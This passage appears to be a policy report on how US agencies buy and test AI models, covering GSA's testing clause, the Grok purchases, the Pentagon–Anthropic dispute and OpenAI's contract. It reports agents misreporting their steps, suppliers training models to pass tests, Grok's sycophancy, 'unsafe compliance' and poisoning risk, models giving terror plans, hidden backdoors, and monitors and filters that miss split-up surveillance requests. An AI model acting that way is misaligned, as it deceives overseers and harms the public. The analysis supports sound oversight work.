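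Testing the deployed system matters because the supplier may have added a system prompt, a store of documents, filters, and software that routes easy questions to a cheaper model. A score in the developer's system card covers none of these. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private buyers to try out the testing arrangements during a pilot, because a demonstration on a separate connection to the model shows little about the service they will use.

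The March draft let the parties to an order renegotiate many of the clause's terms, including those on model changes, but not the testing right. It also protected hidden tests by classing the government's benchmarks as government data, which meant contractors could not use them for training and had to keep human review of them to a minimum. This protection is useful because an agency's test questions for a hosted system pass through the supplier's servers, where the supplier could in principle collect them for training.

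GSA weakened one part of the right to test. The March version stated that the contractor "must provide" tools and interfaces for automated testing, but the final text requires only best efforts. If a product has only a chat window and the contractor's efforts fail, someone at the agency may have to type in 400 questions by hand. The agency also has no duty to test, and an office without data scientists may never do so.

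Automated questions and answers suit chatbots better than agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. For agents, the final clause separately requires the contractor to provide a summary of the intermediate actions the system recorded, the sources it retrieved, the models that handled the task, and the human reviewers who had access. An agency could use this to check an agent's honesty. If the agent reports that it searched three databases and the log shows only one, the report is false even if the final answer is good.

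The contractor has to supply only what the system already performs and records. If a required capability doesn't exist when the agency awards the contract, the contractor can offer an interim arrangement. The clause also includes a sensible warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

### Secret benchmarks

Suppliers objected most strongly to being tested on benchmarks they could not see. The March draft did not require the government to disclose its questions, data or methods, though it could share results to help a contractor fix a problem. In June GSA added an exception requiring the government to disclose the data or methods it had relied on if it terminated a contract because the supplier had failed to correct a breach of the principles.

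Keeping the test secret stops developers from training a model to pass it. ACT accepted that concern as legitimate, but complained that under the June draft a company would learn how the government had judged its model only once its contract was in danger. A company could follow a reasonable reading of the principles and still fail because an agency read them differently. Two agencies might also apply different tests to the same product, and a new administration might change the tests. ACT pointed to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a sign that arbitrary decisions were a real risk. It expected companies to charge more to cover that risk, and small companies, which lack large legal departments, to avoid government contracts.

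The June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). ACT complained that the draft set no minimum time for the fix. A supplier that has to retrain or replace a model may need months.

ACT proposed a compromise. When the parties sign the contract, the government would disclose a "high-level and immutable description" of what it will evaluate, with objective benchmarks as far as practicable. The individual questions could stay secret, and suppliers would get a reasonable period to correct a failure.

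This is close to right, because the two sides are mostly arguing about different things. To stop a supplier from tuning its model to the test, an agency only needs to keep the questions secret. Suppliers need to know the subject matter, the grading rule and the pass mark, and the agency can publish all three along with a few sample questions. If a supplier then improves its chatbot's knowledge of benefit rules because the test covers them, the agency gets a more knowledgeable chatbot.

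Keeping the questions "immutable" could cause problems, though, because benefit rules change and questions leak or become too easy. A contract could fix the grading rule and the pass mark for its whole term but let the agency replace questions with new ones of the same kind. The agency could show that the new set is no harder by running both sets on the same version of the system.

Secrecy about what a test is meant to detect is harder to justify. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worried that officials could label some content ideological and then refuse to work with the vendor. Her concern is stronger because GSA removed the rule against contractors embedding ideological judgments, while the final clause still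 lets the government test for ideological content and suspend a system at any time. A vendor could therefore lose its users for failing to meet a standard that isn't in its contract.

### Resellers and model developers

The March draft held a reseller responsible for the company that supplied the model in its product, even if the two had no subcontract. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and uses a model under a click-through agreement it cannot negotiate. That company would have been responsible for the model provider's compliance with the entire clause.

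In June GSA tried to pass the duties down the supply chain. It defined four roles (developer, service provider, integrator and operator) and wrote flow-down terms for each that could apply to companies outside the main contract, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026).

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products and services to the government, replied in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors integrate or use someone else's LLMs. It said these contractors cannot guarantee that the model is neutral, stop its provider's staff from reviewing content, or force the provider to disclose a system's intermediate steps. The June draft also gave contractors 30 days after award to certify whether anyone had configured the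 model to comply with foreign laws or policies. The Coalition said model providers typically don't share this information with their customers.

The Coalition asked for a safe harbour so that a contractor would not be liable for a breach caused by a model provider's refusal to cooperate. PSC called the flow-down duties unworkable for companies that publish a model's weights, and ACT wanted GSA to exempt open-source developers that don't host a service. Will quotes a principle proposed by Bruce Andrews of Nvidia: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

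GSA largely adopted it. The final text drops the four roles, and the main contractor must pass the terms on only to subcontractors that both handle government data and do AI work such as design, deployment or monitoring. The main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause but need only make "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. It demonstrates compliance through the terms in its subcontracts, attestations from subcontractors and records of its own checks.

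Nvidia's principle works well for privacy, because a company that never receives government data cannot leak it, but it works badly for accuracy. A developer that publishes an open-weight model without hosting it may have more influence over the system's answers than anyone else, yet it has no obligations to the government under the clause. The duty to make reasonable efforts to "train" the LLM then falls on a reseller that did not train it. If an agency asks why the model invents grant rules, it may receive only signed statements instead of an explanation.

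Resellers are right that they cannot vouch for how a developer trained a model, but their objection goes too far when applied to the finished product. A reseller can choose between models, write the system prompt, connect the product to reliable documents, test the result, and decline a new version that performs worse, so it can promise a certain error rate for the system it delivers, at a price that reflects the risk. The Coalition's safe harbour would leave the agency to bear the loss when a model provider refuses to help, although the agency has even less influence over that provider than the reseller does. A fairer compromise would hold the reseller responsible for how the system performs but limit what it owes, for example to replacing the model or refunding part of the price.

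### When the model changes

The final clause requires the contractor to notify the government of a material change that increases bias, weakens guardrails, or degrades the performance or truthfulness of outputs. The contractor has seven calendar days to give notice and must describe the change, its purpose, how it evaluated the change, and any negative effects it found.

Suppliers had feared something much broader, because the June draft defined a material change to include "any modification that could affect" the trustworthiness, security or operational integrity of a system. ACT pointed out that almost any software update could meet this definition, and that contractors would have to collect and report hundreds or thousands of changes. An agency that received so many notices would probably stop reading them.

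The final duty has a different flaw, which is that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the degradation, not from when it makes the change. A contractor that never tests its updates may therefore have nothing to report, which gives it an advantage over one that tests carefully. Users may also have relied on the worse version for weeks before anyone notices. Requiring contractors to run an agreed set of tests before each update would remove the advantage of not testing.

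The clause works better when a supplier replaces a model outright. Before discontinuing the old model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to both at once, with a minimum of 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. An agency can then put the same questions to both and compare the answers. The old model provides the baseline, so the parties don't need to agree on an acceptable accuracy rate. But the clause does not guarantee access, and because suppliers choose their own version numbers, an important change may come with only the 15-day period.

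If another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. Zava gives a current example of how much time this might leave. On 30 September, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A reseller that waited the full five business days would have left its customer about 54 days, enough for the 30-day comparison if the replacement was ready. OpenAI was also due to shut down its evaluation tools on 30 November, so an agency that relied on them would have had to rebuild its test while trying to use it.

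### After a bad result

If the benefits chatbot gets 60 of the agency's 400 questions wrong, the agency can suspend it that afternoon. Both drafts provided for suspension until the contractor had dealt with its performance issues, but under the final text the government can suspend use "at any time". The agency can therefore protect claimants quickly, without having to argue about its test.

Getting money back is harder. The clause sets no pass mark, so a score of 85% correct is neither a pass nor a failure. Even a very low score would be only evidence, not proof, that the supplier had not made reasonable efforts. The supplier must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, but wrong answers are not by themselves a violation. Federal agencies can usually end a contract for their own convenience without proving a breach, but then they cannot charge the supplier for removing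 the system.

If the agency terminates for cause, the supplier's liability for those removal costs is capped at 25% of the affected order. On a $400,000 order, the cap is $100,000, which may well cover the work. But on an order for 10,000 of the one-dollar licences GSA has negotiated, it would be $2,500, which might not pay for a week of a technician's time.

The clause specifies who tests the system and which version they test, and it does this better than the budget office's memo on truthful models. But it defines the behaviour loosely and sets no threshold, and its strongest remedy doesn't depend on the test.

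GSA could hardly have set one performance threshold for every purchase, but an agency can set its own when it places an order. It could require the deployed system to answer at least 95% of a described type of question correctly, with people reviewing disputed answers. The contractor would have 30 days to fix a failure before the agency withheld payment. These terms would oblige the contractor to achieve a specific result, which the agency could check using the testing right in GSA's clause.

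## Grok in US federal agencies

xAI's chatbot Grok had a well-known behaviour problem before most federal agencies could buy it. In early July 2025 it posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler replies on the social network X. According to FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*, this happened after someone had apparently added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims. The line later disappeared. Over the next 15 months the government bought or adopted Grok several times, although some of its own staff had tested the model and warned against it.

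### Timeline

- 14 July 2025: xAI promoted a new range of products called Grok for Government, and Fortune (2025) reported on its contract with the Defense Department, worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic won contracts too, according to Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.
- August 2025: GSA launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try AI models free of charge. Grok was not on it. Wired reported that GSA had planned to offer Grok to agencies but dropped the deal after the July posts.
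- 25 September 2025: GSA (2025) announced a deal after all. Any federal agency could buy Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for $0.42 until March 2027.
- 23 February 2026: Axios reported that the Pentagon had agreed to use Grok in classified systems.
- 27 February 2026: The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) revealed that a GSA team had written a critical assessment of Grok.
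- 31 August 2026: The Pentagon added Grok to GenAI.mil, a portal meant for more than 3 million military and civilian staff and contractors, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.
- 29 September 2026: The White House launched America.gov, a public chatbot that GSA runs on Gemini and Grok.

President Trump signed the order on truthful and neutral models nine days after the defence contract became public. OMB's memo on applying the order came out in December, too late to shape GSA's deal. The memo exempts national security systems.

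### Testing before the purchases

Little is public about what the Pentagon tested before it signed its contract with xAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon's AI office had declined to use Grok under President Biden. The office's concerns included weak safety guardrails, training data that was hard to trace, and too little red-teaming by xAI. The same office awarded xAI the contract in July 2025. A former defence employee told NBC News that xAI was a late addition to the list of winners.

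The National Security Agency also reviewed several LLMs in November 2024. It found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Anthropic's Claude, and the findings deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. But the review is classified and predates Grok 4, so it is weak evidence about the model that agencies could buy in 2025.

Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, outlined the agency's testing to FedScoop in August 2025. He said GSA tests a model with no system prompt, with an ordinary one, and with a "negative" one. This suits the July failure well, because a model that behaves acceptably under one prompt may behave badly under another. GSA could study Grok 3 through Microsoft's cloud service, but that is not the finished product an agency buys.

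According to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, an official said when GSA announced the deal that its AI safety team had analysed Grok 3 and Grok 4. The team had also tried to reproduce the July outputs, tested for systemic bias and looked for the root cause. The chief data officer's office then determined that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines. The official's account includes no scores and does not make clear whether the team reproduced the outputs.

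The deal also covered Grok 4 Fast, which the official did not list among the models tested. Whitman had said that GSA approves "families" of models, which may explain the omission. But this approach assumes that a faster or later version behaves like the other models in its family.

### How USAi evaluates models

GSA runs three evaluations on a model before adding it to USAi, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says*. The first covers safety, including whether the model produces hate speech. The second measures how well it answers questions, and the third is red-teaming. Whitman said GSA approves model families based on their "passing" these evaluations, and that the results go to a safety board, which decides whether the model meets its standards. He did not say what score counts as a pass.

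Agencies can then run standard sets of tests on the platform themselves, compare models' answers side by side, and export the results for internal reviews or outside audits, according to Whitman (2025), in *AI strategies and compliance plan*. GSA also tells users which models have the highest and lowest bias scores. Its officials have described these scores as information for agencies and have not mentioned publishing them. Each agency gets its own copy of the platform, and GSA cannot see how another agency's staff use the models. This protects agencies' privacy, but if one agency discovers that a model invents benefit rules, the others may not hear about it.

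A poor result on USAi does not block a purchase. After trying a model there, an agency can buy it through the normal federal marketplace, and David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, said that every agency has to decide for itself what is acceptable. Grok was not on USAi when GSA put it on sale for 42 cents, and it was still missing five months later. Agencies could therefore buy Grok without being able to compare it with its rivals on the platform GSA had built for such comparisons.

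GSA sets conditions for its own use of AI that it does not apply to the models it offers other agencies. Under Whitman's plan, an oversight committee reviews every request to use AI, and high-impact uses need an independent evaluation plan and real-world test results before deployment.

In March 2026 GSA brought in NIST's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop methods for evaluating "performance, security, and functionality" on USAi. The two bodies will also produce guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. The announcement doesn't mention truthfulness or neutrality, and it gives CAISI no power to stop a purchase, but better methods should still help agencies that want to test systems.

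### The critical assessment

In its report, which reached top officials at the agency, the GSA team wrote that Grok's safety failures were not limited to edge cases but reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Unsafe compliance means doing what a user asks when the model should refuse. According to Wilkins's summary of the Journal's reporting, *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*, GSA also regarded Grok as too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate.

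The public account of the assessment omits the test questions, scores, model version and date, so it is hard to tell whether the assessment contradicts GSA's clearance of Grok 4 in September. Both could be right, because "unguarded" presumably means without added filters or a protective system prompt, and the safety team's guidelines may have required such protections. If so, agencies buying Grok needed to know which protections to add, and the report would have been useful to them.

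People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that the safety concerns were the main reason Grok was not available on USAi. Early in 2026, GSA officials were told to put xAI's logo on the platform, and the site then showed the logo but did not offer Grok.

In response to the concerns, Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing arm, said the agency had "followed established procedures" and was determined to "keep it on schedule", probably meaning GSA's purchasing Schedule. In June 2026 GSA still listed Grok at 42 cents per agency.

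Warnings also came from inside the Pentagon, where the team of Matthew Johnson, the chief of responsible AI, had circulated memos questioning whether Grok met government ethics standards. Johnson left in February 2026, partly over concerns that safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. Others who had reviewed Grok for the government told the Journal that it was more susceptible than other models to "data poisoning", in which manipulated or false data corrupts a model.

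Grok nevertheless joined GenAI.mil that August, after clearing Impact Level 5, a security standard for environments that store and process sensitive unclassified data. A chatbot can meet this standard and still give false answers or help users with dangerous requests. There is no public sign that the Pentagon had an equivalent standard for the chatbot's behaviour.

America.gov shows another limit of testing before a purchase. On launch day, the chatbot told the Associated Press that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the outcome of the 2020 election. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the site began refusing "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch. Test results from that morning would have been out of date by the evening. The change probably came from whoever operates the site, so even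 a reliable test of Gemini or Grok would not have predicted how the chatbot answered the public.

### Objections and replies

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen has campaigned to remove Grok from federal agencies. By February 2026 it had sent OMB three letters, the third signed by more than 30 organisations, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. It argues that the government is breaking its own rules. When GSA announced its deal, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said that OMB's guidance requires agencies to stop using unsafe and untrustworthy systems, and that Grok fell short on accuracy, neutrality and risk mitigation. A later article in Notice & Comment added that a system fails procurement standards if its developer hasn't demonstrated "robust, publicly verifiable safety testing".

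Branch has plenty of evidence of bad outputs, but the rules contain little to measure them against because the truth-seeking principle has no passing score. Grok's defenders could argue that the July posts came from a public product with an unusual system prompt, which a federal buyer need not use. The best answer to that defence is that GSA, in its own assessment, found a tendency that went beyond isolated cases.

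Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model are "pretty harsh". An article in Lawfare complained that the administration had not acted on this. Before applying a penalty, someone would have to decide how untruthful a model must be to warrant one.

Members of Congress have mostly asked for information. In 2025 House Democrats questioned GSA about cybersecurity and the benefit to Musk's businesses. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter on 15 March how the Pentagon had dealt with the concerns that GSA and the National Security Agency had raised. She also asked whether it had put Grok through any "Test and Evaluation" process, which she described as typical of every other defence purchase.

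The agencies' public replies dealt mainly with procedure. In July 2025 GSA told Fortune that it welcomed American models that "abide by our terms and conditions". A Pentagon spokesman said the department was "excited" to have xAI on board. xAI did not respond to Fortune or the Journal. In January 2026 it restricted Grok's image tools to paying customers, after users had made sexualised images with them. Warren cites an estimate of more than 3 million such images, including over 23,000 of children.

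### Whether testing affected the purchases

xAI does seem to have lost one sale because its product fell short. In April 2026 it failed to win a bid to build a Grok-powered product for the Department of Veterans Affairs. A person familiar with the matter said the chatbot had not met the department's requirements, according to The Star's *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026). This rests on one anonymous source, and the requirements are not public, so they may have had nothing to do with truthfulness or safety. But the department had requirements that a bidder could fail, and GSA's deal had no published equivalent.

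Federal use of Grok was also low by May 2026. Three IT staff at the Department of Agriculture told reporters they weren't aware of anyone there using it, although the department said it was "proud to sponsor Grok". Internal warnings may have contributed to the low use, but so may Grok's performance. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told the Journal that Grok and Claude were not "peers in performance" for military customers.

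GSA could have removed Grok. It removed Anthropic from both USAi and its purchasing Schedule on President Trump's instruction, and its announcement cited no test result. The assessment of Grok came with no such instruction, and no published rule required GSA to act on it. In this case, testing without a binding pass mark helped keep Grok off a free trial platform but did not stop its sale.

A pass mark might not have changed that, because officials who wanted Grok could have set the mark low or granted an exception. But if the mark had been published, an official who approved a failing model would at least have had to record an exception and defend it. Musk had been an adviser to the president, so this is an unusual case to generalise from.

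The pass mark would also have to be realistic. In November 2026 GAO reported that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had all produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). A rule excluding any model that gave one dangerous answer would have ruled out all four. A maximum failure rate on a defined set of requests would let agencies distinguish between them.

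Agencies also have different needs. US officials found Grok good at imitating an adversary in war games, where a more cautious model might do worse. This supports GSA's policy of letting each agency decide what is acceptable, at least for specialised work, but it does not justify having no minimum standard for a chatbot that any agency can buy for general use. GSA's offer of Grok expires in March 2027, and GSA could make any renewal conditional on a stated test score, using the right to test in its new contract clause.

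## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract limits

GSA removed Anthropic in February 2026 because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep prohibiting Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. The Pentagon did not object to the model's quality. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

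The dispute began over how the Pentagon could use the model, but soon spread to what the model refuses to do and Anthropic's power to change the model. A contract can limit all three, but each has to be verified in a different way.

| What the contract limits | Example of a term | Who must comply | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's uses | No mass surveillance of Americans | The buyer | See what staff ask the model to do |
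| The model's refusals | The model declines at most 2% of an agreed set of lawful requests | The supplier | Send the requests and count |
| Changes to the model | No new version without the buyer's approval | The supplier | Control installation and retest each version |

Unlike the civilian demands for truthful and neutral answers, a limit on use binds the buyer, so the Pentagon could breach it even if the model worked perfectly.

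### From negotiation to litigation

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always barred the two uses. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

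Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position in emails to the department. Anthropic believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. It also believed that AI had enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

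On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

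Anthropic went to two courts because the department had invoked two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied the statute. A week later Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports the government's position that the second designation was a separate action under a different law.

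The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that second designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority gave the department's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

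### Why the courts disagreed

The two statutes define a supply-chain risk differently. The one in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts and hacks, which in her view did not include a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. The statute in the appeals case, which does not mention an adversary, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use.

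Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals majority, first noted that Anthropic admits it encodes restrictions into Claude to stop it performing certain tasks, and that these had blocked requests from government users "on more than one occasion". A dispute then arose over whether the contract allowed the department to use Claude in an overseas military operation. Katsas wrote that this left the department uncertain whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

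The majority therefore treated the supplier's power over the model as a reason to doubt how Claude would behave in future. It seems to have inferred that a company that already builds in limits, and disagrees with its customer about acceptable uses, may build in more of them.

Lin's order gives a milder account of such incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Michael told the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. This is weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a model, but the appeals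 court only had to decide whether the department had enough support for seeing a risk.

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals majority noted that the department had kept negotiating while Amodei published his views, and acted only when the talks failed. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," Katsas wrote, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

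Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

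### What a supplier can see

If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two limits and then broken them, the company might never have found out. Lin's order describes the limits as "purely contractual". Anthropic supplies the model to the department or one of its main contractors and cannot read the prompts that staff send. The government version of Claude includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

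When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

A use limit can still have some effect without monitoring, because government lawyers read contracts and an official who wants to break the limit may have to explain why to a colleague. But the supplier has to rely on the customer's honesty, or on a leak, to enforce the limit.

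### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. It published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". The contract bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause adds no requirement for human control beyond those rules.

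OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies on weapons and surveillance as they stood when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published passage of the contract gives a version date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. Other parts may settle the point, but The Intercept (2026) noted in March that OpenAI had not released the full contract.

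On 2 March the company announced new contract terms that bar the department from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans at home, including "deliberate" tracking with personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use the system. The new wording is more specific than the original ban on "unconstrained monitoring", but, like the White House's rule against intentionally partisan models, it requires proof of intent. An analyst who collects Americans' messages while looking for foreigners could deny intending to spy on Americans.

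Besides relying on the contract's wording, OpenAI hosts the model in the cloud, runs its own safety filters and keeps "full discretion" over them. Its staff with security clearances work alongside the government. The company says these measures let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines, and that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

This is a real advantage over Anthropic's position, although a filter has access to only part of the activity. It could flag a request to follow a named American around a city, but it might miss surveillance that analysts had split into a thousand dull requests to match addresses. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself, which its cloud-only arrangement excludes. That is true of a drone that has lost its connection, but a connected weapon could send images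 to the cloud and act on the reply, so preventing this use still depends partly on the filters and the contract.

OpenAI's safeguards also give the supplier considerable power over a working system. If the company tightens a filter during an operation, requests that previously succeeded may fail. Michael had warned that Anthropic could alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", but by OpenAI's own description, OpenAI is the company that can change how its system responds after deployment. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more because the company accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, but it would then be relying on a promise rather than a technical barrier.

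### A requirement to refuse less

Contract papers obtained by The Intercept include an attempt to specify the model's behaviour directly. One document describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says this was a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract leaves it out. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon later said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

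The phrase is a poor specification because it sets no maximum refusal rate, and the document does not describe the requests that the model should accept. A supplier could call a rate of 10% minimal if its public model refused 40% of the same requests.

GSA's March draft, which banned refusals based on a vendor's own policies, had a similar aim. A better clause would define the tasks, such as translating intercepted messages or planning supply routes, and limit how often the model may refuse requests in a hidden test set. It could also list requests the model should refuse, so that the supplier couldn't pass by removing every safeguard.

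### Whether a model has changed

Michael's four-page memo contains the government's whole rationale for the California designation. In it, he warned of a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might hide biases or backdoors. Much of this worry depends on where the model runs. Once Anthropic has delivered Claude to a national security system, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, and the model doesn't change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, and the department decides when to install it. The buyer can also keep a digital fingerprint of the delivered files and check that they stay the same, which it can't do with a model the supplier hosts.

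The government backed away from the claim that Anthropic had access to deployed models. It argued instead that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter a future model before delivery to reflect its own moral and policy judgments, whatever the contract required.

Testing partly addresses the government's fear. Before the department approves a new version of Claude, it and outside cloud companies give the model prompts that resemble real tasks, then compare its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. They would probably expose a model that had begun to refuse targeting work in general, but they could easily miss one that misbehaves only in a rare situation nobody thought to try. The fear is therefore reasonable, but it applies to every supplier of such models, and the government conceded in California that Claude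 is technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in that the department no longer trusted it.

The Pentagon's weapons directive, DoD Directive 3000.09, is much stricter than the civilian memo on truthful models, which requires no tests. As OpenAI's contract summarises it, the directive requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic environments before deployment. But a chatbot that summarises reports for an intelligence analyst is not a weapon, and neither the contract's summary nor Lin's description of the tests on Claude gives a pass mark.

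### Who should decide

The government's best argument is that elected officials, answerable to courts and voters, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, objects to the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical" supplier reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). For example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to approve an exception. Some critics of military AI share the concern about private control. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that it was worrying to see private companies make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately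 state obligations".

Anthropic's best argument is that a company may decline to sell a product for a job it considers unsafe. Similarly, a crane manufacturer can state a maximum load without claiming authority over the building site. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

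The comparison with a crane suits the weapons limit better than the surveillance limit, because whether Claude can tell a soldier from a farmer reliably enough is partly a question of measurement. The parties could have agreed that the ban would end once a named version of Claude stayed below a stated error rate in realistic trials run by testers both sides accepted. They would still have had to negotiate the rate, and Anthropic might have refused any figure the Pentagon could accept.

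No test could have settled the surveillance limit in the same way, because Anthropic's main objection was that the law permits too much. If neither side gave way, the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Lin pointed out that it could do so without the designation. The government replied that ordinary purchasing powers would not address the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor, with Claude inside other companies' products. Lin answered that existing subcontractor rules seemed able to address that risk, and that nothing in the record explained why the Pentagon thought them inadequate.

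## UK guidance for government buyers of AI

Few rules oblige a British government department to specify or test the behaviour of a chatbot it buys. Procurement law, mainly the Procurement Act 2023, governs how the department runs the competition. The government has published plenty on buying AI, but most of it is advisory. A Ministry of Defence directive goes further and makes performance targets and testing compulsory for the ministry's own staff.

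### Questions that nobody scores

The UK government uses procurement policy notes to tell departments and their agencies how to buy. One of these notes, *PPN 017* (2025), deals with AI, but mainly with suppliers' use of it to write bids. It is an "information note" and states that it is not "a new call for action".

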